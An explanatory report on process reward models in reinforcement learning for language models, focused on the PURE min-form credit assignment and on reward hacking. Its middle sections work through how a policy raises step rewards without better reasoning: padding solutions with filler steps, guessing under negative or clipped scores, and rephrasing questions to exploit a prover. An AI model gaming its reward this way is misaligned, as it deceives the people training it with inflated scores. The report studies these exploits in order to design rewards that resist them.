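# Step-level rewards in reinforcement learning for language models: the PURE method and reward hacking

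## How step-by-step rewards enter the training of a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics, the score can come from an answer checker, a rule-based program that compares the final answer with the known one. It can also come from a process reward model (PRM), a second neural network that scores every reasoning step. The checker is hard to exploit but gives only one score per response. A PRM's step scores provide more information to learn from, but a model in training can find ways to raise them without reasoning any better, which is a form of reward hacking. PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), a method that Cheng, Qiao and colleagues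 proposed in *Stop Summation* (2025), is meant to keep the step scores and remove one cause of this reward hacking.

### One problem, eight responses

In a school algebra problem, a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14.

The model in training is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the prompt and everything written so far. In symbols, this probability is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$, where q is the prompt, y the response and θ the model's weights. Suppose the policy samples eight responses, the number Cheng and colleagues used, and two of them end with the answer 14. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

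Training then has to turn these rewards into changes at individual tokens. The return of a token is the total reward from that token to the end of the response:

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

The discount factor γ shrinks rewards that lie further ahead; for language models it is usually 1. If the only reward comes at the end, every token in a response has the same return, namely that final reward. The oldest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction

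$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The gradient of a token's log-probability is the change in weights that would make the token more likely, and the return sets how strongly to apply that change. The return excludes rewards from before the token, because the token cannot influence them. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) derive this in full in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

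Raw returns give a noisy training signal. If two of eight responses are right and rewards are 0 and 1, the six wrong responses contribute nothing to the update, while every token in the two right ones is made more likely. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy would normally get on the prompt, to obtain the advantage, $A_t = R_t - b$. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token being scored, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average.

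Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, obtains its baseline from a second trained network, typically about as large as the policy. Two cheaper methods take it from the group of responses. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) brought to language-model training, compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

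Here G is the number of responses in the group. In the example a right response gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, $\bar r$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $s_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

The same group now gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. The division by the standard deviation is the important change, since subtracting the full mean instead of the leave-one-out mean only rescales the advantages, by 7/8 for a group of eight. The division enlarges the update on very hard and very easy problems, where rewards vary little. If only one response in eight is right, for example, its advantage is 2.65. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, left the division out for this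 reason.

The update raises the probability of every token in the two right responses and lowers it in the six wrong ones. PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so changing the probability beyond a set limit on a single batch doesn't further improve the training objective.

Many training set-ups add a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

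$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}$$

PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts an estimate of it directly into the loss. The penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in PURE. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many codebases for reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

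### Why outcome rewards are sparse

An outcome reward, one reward for the whole response, leaves two gaps. The first is that it doesn't distinguish correct steps from wrong ones within a response. If a wrong solution sets up the equation correctly and then writes 5x = 6x − 7, all its tokens receive −0.29, including those of the correct set-up. Other responses with the same set-up may reach the correct answer, 14, and raise the probability of those tokens again, so the policy can still learn which line was wrong, but only over many samples.

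The other gap is between responses. If all eight are wrong, the baseline is 0, every advantage is 0, and the reward teaches nothing. The same happens if all eight are right. With a success rate p and G independent samples, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, p = 0.05. With G = 8, the chance that all the samples fail or all succeed is 0.95⁸ plus a negligible term, or about 66%, so about two groups in three are wasted. The chance is below 1% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.01. With the 64 samples per question that DeepSeekMath used, the 66% falls to about 4%, but this requires eight times as many samples.

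A common remedy is to discard the uninformative groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response, a rule it takes from an earlier algorithm named DAPO, and OLMo 3 and the reasoning model Magistral use similar filters. Filtering keeps uninformative groups out of the update, but the policy has already used computation to generate them. At p = 0.05 and G = 8, it must generate about three groups for each one kept. A PRM can make use of the discarded groups, since eight wrong solutions rarely go wrong at the same step and their step scores will differ.

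### How a process reward model gets its labels

A typical process reward model (PRM) is a language model modified to output a number between 0 and 1. Its input is the problem and the solution up to the end of a step. It is trained on labeled steps, usually with the binary cross-entropy loss $-[\,y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,]$, where $y$ is the label and $r$ is the PRM's score. The loss is small when the score is near the label.

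Human judgement is the most direct source of labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When choosing solutions to label, the team favoured those that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly.

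The labels in PRM800K stop at the first wrong step, which reduces the labelling work and makes the comparison with outcome labels fairer. During reinforcement learning, however, a policy usually keeps writing after a mistake, and a PRM trained on these labels must then score steps of a kind its training data contains no examples of.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with sampling. From each step of a solution, a language model called the completer writes eight continuations to the end, and a program checks the eight answers. The step's soft label is the fraction of answers that are correct. Its hard label is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, from roughly 170,000 solutions to grade-school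 word problems in GSM8K and 270,000 solutions to competition problems in MATH.

Sampling scales well, but it infers the quality of a step indirectly, from outcomes, as *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. Other sources of labels fall between human labelling and sampling. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe one project that takes step labels from formal verification tools and another that asks people only where the automatic signal is uncertain.

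### Two meanings of a step score

A human label in PRM800K records whether a step is correct given what the solution has already established, while a Math-Shepherd label records whether a solution that begins this way is likely to end in a right answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call the first kind correctness-based and the second value-based. They cite work suggesting that the two could be orthogonal, meaning that one need not predict the other.

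If the completer solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a first step that accurately restates the question should score near 1 as a judgement of correctness, but only about 0.05 as a forecast of success, because restating the question brings the answer no closer. All eight continuations fail 66% of the time (0.95^8), and the hard label is then 0 even though the step is correct. The hard label can also be 1 for a step that contains a mistake, if one of the eight continuations corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer.

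The choice between scoring steps for correctness and scoring them for value determines what a policy can be rewarded for during training. A correctness score rewards any true statement, whether or not it helps solve the problem. A value score gives little reward for unhelpful true statements on hard problems, but on easy problems it rewards nearly every step, because almost any beginning leads to a correct answer. The value score also depends on which model completes the solution. If that model is much weaker or stronger than the policy, the score will be a poor estimate of the policy's own chance of success.

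### Putting the rewards together

Set-ups that use both kinds of reward usually add them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the general objective, which for step rewards becomes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + C(q,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)}\right]$$

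Here r_k is the PRM's score for step k of K, C(q, y) is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if not, and the last term is the KL penalty. The weight α sets how much step scores count relative to right answers. Setting α to zero gives ordinary training on checked answers, and dropping C gives training on the PRM alone, which needs no known answers.

The policy generates tokens but the PRM scores steps, so implementations assign each step's reward to its last token and give every other token zero. The definition of the return then determines how later rewards affect the credit given to earlier tokens. In the step-level version of GRPO, DeepSeekMath normalises all step rewards in the group by their common mean and standard deviation, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards of its own step and all later ones. If the normalised rewards of a four-step solution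 are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, the advantages from first step to last are 0, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. The third step has a negative advantage despite its positive reward because the sum includes the fourth step's −1.5.

This rule for dividing credit among the steps is called credit assignment. Adding up the step rewards is standard throughout reinforcement learning, and this report calls it sum-form credit assignment.

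In an early test of summed step rewards, Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with PPO on Math-Shepherd's step scores. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%. The same training with a learned outcome reward model, which scores only the whole solution, reached 31.3%. The comparison did not include training with the answer checker, so it does not show whether step scores help when the true outcome is available.

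### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or even while harming it. An answer checker allows some reward hacking, since a response that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still gets the full reward. A PRM, which is a learned judge, allows much more. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back, at the step level, the gameability that answer checking had removed. *VeriGate* (2026), which gates step scores by the answer checker, similarly argues that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic errors in them.

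Over-optimisation is what hacking looks like on a training curve. Past some point the learned reward keeps rising while true performance stops rising with it, and often falls. The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose and then declined. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

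$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. By the same formula, a policy that travels e ≈ 2.7 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained.

In their experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

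Training the reward model on more data raises the limit slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K here is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further optimisation adds no gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Both studies used reward models that score whole responses, so their curves do not apply exactly to PRMs, but the same mechanism does because a PRM is also an imperfect proxy learned from limited data.

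### From ranking answers to training on them

PRMs first proved useful in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N solutions and the PRM picks one, without any training of the model. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM this way on recent science and mathematics exams, using 100 solutions per problem. It picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. If a PRM can tell good solutions from bad ones, it seems natural that a policy trained on its scores would learn to write good ones.

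Cheng and colleagues attribute the disappointing results in training to a difference in how step scores are combined. When the scores are used to choose among several solutions, each solution is commonly judged by its lowest score, though Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores. Training adds them up instead. PURE uses the lowest score in training too, so the worst step determines the value of the whole solution.

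Selection and reinforcement learning differ in a second way, which changing the sum does not remove. Selection shifts the distribution of answers by only a limited amount. Picking the best of N moves it by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 5.9 even for N = 1,024, and every candidate is still something the original model would write. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. After enough updates, the PRM is scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

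## What the arithmetic of step rewards lets a model gain

A policy can exploit a process reward model (PRM) even when the PRM makes no mistakes. Suppose a correctness-based PRM, consistent with its training labels, scores every true statement about 0.9, whether or not it is relevant. If the policy's reward is the sum of these scores, a solution with K true steps gets about 0.9K, and the simplest way to increase the reward is to write more steps.

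### Padding under a summed return

Gao and colleagues gave step rewards a weight of 1 and a right answer a weight of 5. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the return from step k of a K-step solution is then

$$R_k = \sum_{i=k}^{K} r_i + 5\,C(q,y)$$

Six filler steps scored 0.9 each add 5.4 to the total reward, more than the 5 given for a correct answer. A wrong solution with six filler steps therefore gets a higher total reward than a correct solution without them, if their other steps score the same.

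The policy can pad correct solutions too, but correctness becomes a small part of the reward. Raising the chance of a right answer from 30% to 50% adds 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the expected reward, barely more than the 0.9 from one extra filler step. At each step boundary, the policy can end the response and get no further reward, or write another filler step and get 0.9 plus whatever follows. Ending has the lower return, so the update makes it less likely.

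Changing the usual settings doesn't remove this incentive. Raising the weight of a right answer from 5 to 50 moves the break-even point from 6 filler steps to 56. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, endless filler is worth up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, while a right answer with a weight of 5 is worth about 0.6 when it is twenty steps away. The KL penalty, for which Gao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1, subtracts 0.1 × ln(1/p) when the policy always writes a step that the reference model writes with probability p. Filler therefore still earns a net reward unless p is at or below e⁻⁹, about one in 8,100, where the penalty cancels the 0.9 reward for a filler step.

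Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language models. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that, in tasks that end, repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

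### Negative scores favour short answers

Lowering every score by a constant can reverse the incentive. A shift of c per step changes the total for a K-step solution by cK, so it can change which of two solutions has the higher total if their lengths differ. If scores average −0.2, ten steps total −2.0 and two steps total −0.4. Cutting eight steps therefore gains 1.6, enough to make up for a 32-point fall in the chance of a right answer, and in the extreme case the model just guesses.

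DeepSeekMath's normalisation of step scores gives the policy an incentive both to add filler and to skip difficult steps. If the scores have an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a line of filler scored at 0.9 gets a reward of +1, while a difficult but necessary step scored at 0.5 gets −1.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that limit how much the step scores can add. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

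$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

No step can then earn anything, so padding cannot raise the return. Delta instead subtracts the next step's score and ignores the score of the final step:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

Adding these rewards from step k onwards cancels everything except the score of step k:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

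This is a telescoping sum. The return of each step before the last is that step's score plus the reward for the answer. The sum for the whole response is therefore the first step's score plus the reward for the answer, regardless of the response's length.

The table gives the returns for a five-step solution with a weak third step. It uses η = 0.8 and omits the reward for the answer.

| Step | PRM score | Summed return | Clip return | Delta return | Return with Clip, then Delta |
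|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.00 | −0.40 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 3.05 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.15 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the weak third step has a higher return than the good steps after it, only because more steps follow it. Clip penalizes the weak step, but also the two good steps before it. Delta gives each step before the last a return equal to its own score.

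Clip removes all positive step rewards, so the PRM can only discourage steps. A platitude scored 0.81 and a decisive insight scored 0.99 both earn zero. Clip also favours short answers, because an extra step can never raise the total step reward. On a hard problem, a value-based PRM might score every step near 0.05, which gives a penalty of 0.75 per step. A full attempt of eight steps then has a total penalty of 6, while a 5% chance of success adds only 0.25 to the expected reward. The penalty for a one-line guess is at most 0.8, so the policy earns more on average by guessing than by attempting the problem.

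Under Delta, a step receives no credit for the good steps it makes possible, except through the final answer. Delta also leaves an incentive to pad, though a smaller one, which follows from the returns that Gao and colleagues derive. A filler step scored 0.9 has a return of 0.9 plus the expected reward for the answer, while a final step has only the reward for the answer. Adding one filler step before the end therefore gives a higher expected return as long as it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than 18 percentage points.

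This is consistent with the fixed sum for the whole response because a token's return excludes earlier rewards. A token normally cannot influence those rewards, but under Delta it can, because the next step's score is subtracted from each step's reward. A filler step that scores 0.9 therefore lowers the previous step's reward by 0.9. The filler tokens' returns exclude this deduction, and in the returns of earlier tokens, the filler step's own reward cancels it.

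Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive because no step before the last can then have a positive score. In the team's ablation runs, this combination also had the highest greedy accuracy, measured with the model always choosing its most likely next token. PURE's min-form also limits the return, but does so by having the lowest step reward determine it.

### A test on padded solutions

Gao and colleagues also compared the reward designs on padded solutions, without training a policy on them. In their worked example, Tom has 220 baseball cards, wants to keep at least half and must split the rest evenly among five brothers. The solution reaches the answer 110 in a few steps. The team padded it by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done." to the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the closing line, "The answer is: 110". They compared the return of each padded version with that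 of the original. Padding does not change the answer, so any difference comes from the step rewards.

Solutions padded with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step got much higher returns when step scores were simply summed. Clip and Delta kept their returns bounded. Under Clip, the returns fell as the padding grew, which implies that some of the padding scored below η.

Two older remedies, a length penalty and length normalisation, did worse. With the length penalty, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps still received much higher returns. With either remedy, repeating the last sentence enough times gave the padded solution a higher return than the original. The formulas may explain why. Gao and colleagues describe the penalty as constant for each step, but their formula subtracts k × c from step k, so the penalty grows along the solution. With a constant penalty, filler raises the return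 whenever it scores above c, and a penalty large enough to prevent this would also make nearly every useful step lower the return. With the growing penalty and c = 0.05, filler that scores 0.9 still raises the return up to step 17. Extending a four-step solution to 17 steps with such filler adds 4.55 to the return, nearly as much as a right answer does.

Length normalisation divides the sum of the step rewards by the number of steps, giving an average. This limits the gain from padding, but a model can still raise the average by adding any line that scores above it. If a four-step solution averages 0.75 and its closing line scores 0.95, repeating that line eight more times raises the average to about 0.88.

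The test isolates the arithmetic well, but it covers only three patterns that the researchers chose. A policy in training can try others.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model that writes in steps, the state is the question plus the steps so far. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, and add to every move from state s to state s′ the reward

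$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

As Klassen restates the theorem, a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. If γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every episode eventually reach an end state that yields no further reward, and that the potential there be zero. A cap on response length guarantees the first condition.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the end matters. For an episode of N moves with original return U, the shaped return telescopes to

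$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential Φ(s₀) depends only on the question, so it cannot affect which policy is best, but the final potential Φ(s_N) can because it depends on what the agent did. In Grześ's example, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping they are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse end state scores higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes the problem.

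*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential differences are the only added rewards that preserve the best policies under arbitrary rules for moving between states, and that this remains true for a much smaller set of such rules. For a language model, the condition that matters most is that the potential must be zero at the end. Text only grows, so no state recurs, and the running total of step scores is a function of the state. Plain summed step rewards are therefore already potential differences, with the running total as the potential. They fail the theorem only because the potential at the end is the whole total instead of zero, and a model can raise that total by padding its response.

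Delta passes the test at the end of a solution but not at the beginning. With Φ(s_k) = −r_k, its rewards are potential differences, and ignoring the final step's score sets the last potential to zero. But the differences start after the first step instead of at the question, so they sum to the first step's score, which depends on what the policy wrote. Suppose one opening scores 0.95 and leads to a right answer 40% of the time, while another scores 0.45 and succeeds 48% of the time. With a weight of 5 on the answer, their expected total rewards are 2.95 and 2.85, so training favors the less accurate one. Step scores lie between 0 and 1, so at this weight the distortion can outweigh at most 20 percentage points of accuracy.

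Delta also gives the reward for each difference one step early. If the timing were correct, the return from step k would contain the score of step k − 1, which the policy can no longer change. That term would act as a baseline, so it would not change the expected update. The step scores can influence Delta's updates only because Delta departs from the theorem.

Shaping that satisfies the theorem can still affect how fast an agent learns. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the external rewards. Recent work on language models tends to use the theorem as a guide. *TACO* (2026) rewards changes in the correctness of a probe answer when a model uses tools. It calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", partly because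 its training normalises rewards within a group. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping only as a model of what a good step signal would look like.

Papers seem to disagree about whether potentials can safely change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) treats such changes as safe, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. The telescoping sum resolves much of this disagreement, because its terms cancel if each state has the same potential when the response enters it and when it leaves it. A PRM that changes between batches meets this condition as long as a single version scores each whole response.

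### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step for the change it makes in the chance of success. They measure that chance with a second model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. If $P_\mu(s)$ is the probability that prover μ reaches the right answer from state s, the progress of step k is

$$A^\mu_k = P_\mu(s_k) - P_\mu(s_{k-1})$$

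In the fraction problem from the previous section, with the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, suppose the prover succeeds 20% of the time from the question alone, 20% after a restatement of it, 60% after the correct equation and 10% after an algebra mistake. If each step's reward is the change in the success probability, the three steps earn 0, +0.4 and −0.5. Repeating the equation then earns nothing, while a PRM that uses the success probability itself as the reward would give 0.6 for each repetition.

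If training sums these rewards in the usual way, they telescope to the outcome reward, 1 or 0, minus the prover's chance of success from the question alone, which is constant for a given question. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward gives the same optimal policy as the true objective. They also prove that using success probabilities as rewards, without taking differences, can lead to worse policies.

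Setlur and colleagues therefore don't give a step credit for later progress. Their update weights each step by

$$Q^\pi(s_{k-1}, a_k) + \alpha A^\mu_k$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the training policy's own chance of success after writing step $a_k$. The policy can learn something from the second term that it would not learn from outcomes alone, but the optimum is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. With α = 5, the value used for the smaller model, a step with a success chance of 0.50 and progress of 0.10 has a weight of 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.00. A step with a higher success chance of 0.60 but progress of only 0.05 has a lower weight, 0.60 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.85.

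The prover has to differ from the policy. If they are the same, the weight becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi$ minus a term that does not depend on the step, so the expected update is the update from training on outcomes, rescaled. A prover that almost always succeeds, or almost always fails, gives progress near zero at every step. One useful kind of prover samples K solutions from the policy and keeps the best. If a good step raises the policy's own success rate from 5% to 15%, the best-of-4 rate rises from 19% to 48%, which makes the step easier to distinguish. With K = 100, the rate rises only from 99.4% to nearly 100%, so the measured progress is close to zero.

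Setlur and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden five-token sequence. They used nearly exact success probabilities, so errors in a learned reward model could not explain the result. Provers of intermediate strength helped the policy reach 100% accuracy within 350 iterations, while training on the outcome alone was ineffective.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, using learned models to predict progress. Accuracy was more than 7 percentage points higher than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the outcome-only level about six times faster. In 2024 this was one of the first large gains from step rewards in reinforcement learning; they put earlier gains at 1–2%. The 2-billion-parameter starting model was the best prover for both sizes, so a prover need not be stronger than the policy. They also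 tried rewarding a strong prover's success probabilities directly, but the trained policies only rephrased the question, which earns a high reward when the prover can succeed from almost any starting point.

### Whether training finds the exploit

The derivations show which behaviours would raise the reward, but a policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy samples. Gao and colleagues trained their smaller models on batches of 8,192 responses. A filler line found in one response in 8,100 would appear about once per batch and have little effect on the update. If one response in twenty already ends with a redundant summary, each batch contains about 400 examples of padding to reinforce.

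A badly chosen potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can still slow learning and waste exploration, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). Reward formulas also don't predict when accuracy will fall. When Gao and colleagues trained with normalised step scores, accuracy on MATH began to fall sharply only in the third epoch, although the reward formula had not changed.

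## How PURE assigns credit by the worst step

PURE applies the lowest-score rule from answer selection to training, because one false line can ruin a derivation however good the other lines are. Pan and colleagues note that when step scores are summed, a few high-scoring steps can compensate for an incorrect one. Cheng and colleagues consider this summing the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

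### The objective and the return

For a solution whose K steps have the scores r₁ to r_K, PURE maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1,\dots,r_K)\big]$$

averaged over questions and over the policy's own responses. A policy update also needs a return for each step. If w is the worst step, the return of step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Cheng and colleagues reason that the steps before the worst one get the same score as it does because they led the model to write it. Steps after it get zero because they do not affect the minimum score.

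PURE's min-form return stays within the range of a single step score. With scores between −1 and 1, a 40-step solution can have a summed return of up to 40, which makes the reward of 1 for a right answer almost irrelevant. Under the min-form, the step scores contribute at most 1, so they stay comparable to the answer reward at any solution length.

### The soft minimum

Cheng and colleagues implement this return by changing the rewards and leaving the usual summing code in place. Each score is multiplied by a weight:

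$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. The temperature T controls how much larger. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−r_w/T) gives the weight in a form that depends only on the gaps between scores:

$$\frac{\exp(-(r_i-r_w)/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-(r_j-r_w)/T)}$$

For the worst step, the gap is 0 and the numerator is 1. For every other step the gap is positive, assuming no ties, so the numerator shrinks to 0 as T approaches 0. The worst step then gets all the weight and a transformed reward of r_w, while the other steps get 0. Summing the transformed rewards from step t onwards gives r_w if t is at or before the worst step and 0 if t is after it, which matches the return above. As T grows very large, the weights approach equal values and the total approaches the average score, which is the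 length normalisation that Gao and colleagues tested.

PURE uses T = 0.1, so a step's weight falls by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 for every 0.1 its score is above the lowest. The team chose this value after training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 230 steps at each of three temperatures. The average over five mathematics benchmarks was 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. This is thin evidence, because most of the gap between 0.1 and 0.01 comes from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where it amounts to about two problems each. The T = 0.1 scores are also identical on all five benchmarks to the main results for training on step scores alone, although the temperature runs supposedly used checked answers as well, so one of the two entries may be mislabelled.

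### Two worked examples

For a three-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the weights at T = 0.1 are proportional to e⁻⁹, e⁻⁸ and e⁵, or about 0.0001, 0.0003 and 148. The third step therefore gets more than 99.999% of the total weight.

| Step | PRM score | Summed return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Ignoring the baseline, summed returns make the first two steps more likely and the third less likely, while min-form returns make all three less likely. A reward from an answer checker would also make all three less likely if the final answer were wrong.

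The sum seems to give better credit on this one solution, since the first two steps are sound. Over many updates, however, the policy may learn to write good openings and avoid the steps where it tends to fail, so that it ends up writing openings without solutions. The min-form avoids this but penalises sound steps for a later mistake. As with outcome rewards, the policy can learn that the opening was sound only from other samples in which the same opening led to a better result.

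Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from a training run. The first three steps are planning, and the other six carry out the plan with several mistakes. They computed the min-form returns at T = 1. The last column below, which is not in their paper, applies the same formula at T = 0.1, the temperature they used in training.

| Step | PRM score | Summed return | Min-form, T = 1 | Min-form, T = 0.1 |
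|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the sum, the three planning steps become more likely and all later steps less likely, which Cheng and colleagues describe as a shortcut that produces a model that plans but never solves the problem. Under the min-form at T = 1, all nine steps become less likely, with the largest reduction at step 5, the first mistake. They cite this as a sign that the min-form distributes credit sensibly. But at T = 0.1, the four sound steps before step 5 have the same return as step 5, and the mistakes in steps 8 and 9 are barely penalized.

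### From step rewards to token updates

PURE puts each step's transformed reward on the step's last token, as other methods do with their step rewards. If the three steps in the first example have 40, 60 and 50 tokens, the rewards are at tokens 40, 100 and 150. With no discounting, all tokens within a step have the same return. When a checked answer is available, its reward of 1 or 0 goes on the last token of the response.

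The advantage of token t in response i has one part for the checked answer and one for the step scores. With G responses and no discounting, the formula that Wang and colleagues give comes to

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{check}} + \Big(R_{i,t} - \frac{1}{(G-1)N}\sum_{k\ne i}\sum_{l=1}^{N} R_{k,l}\Big)$$

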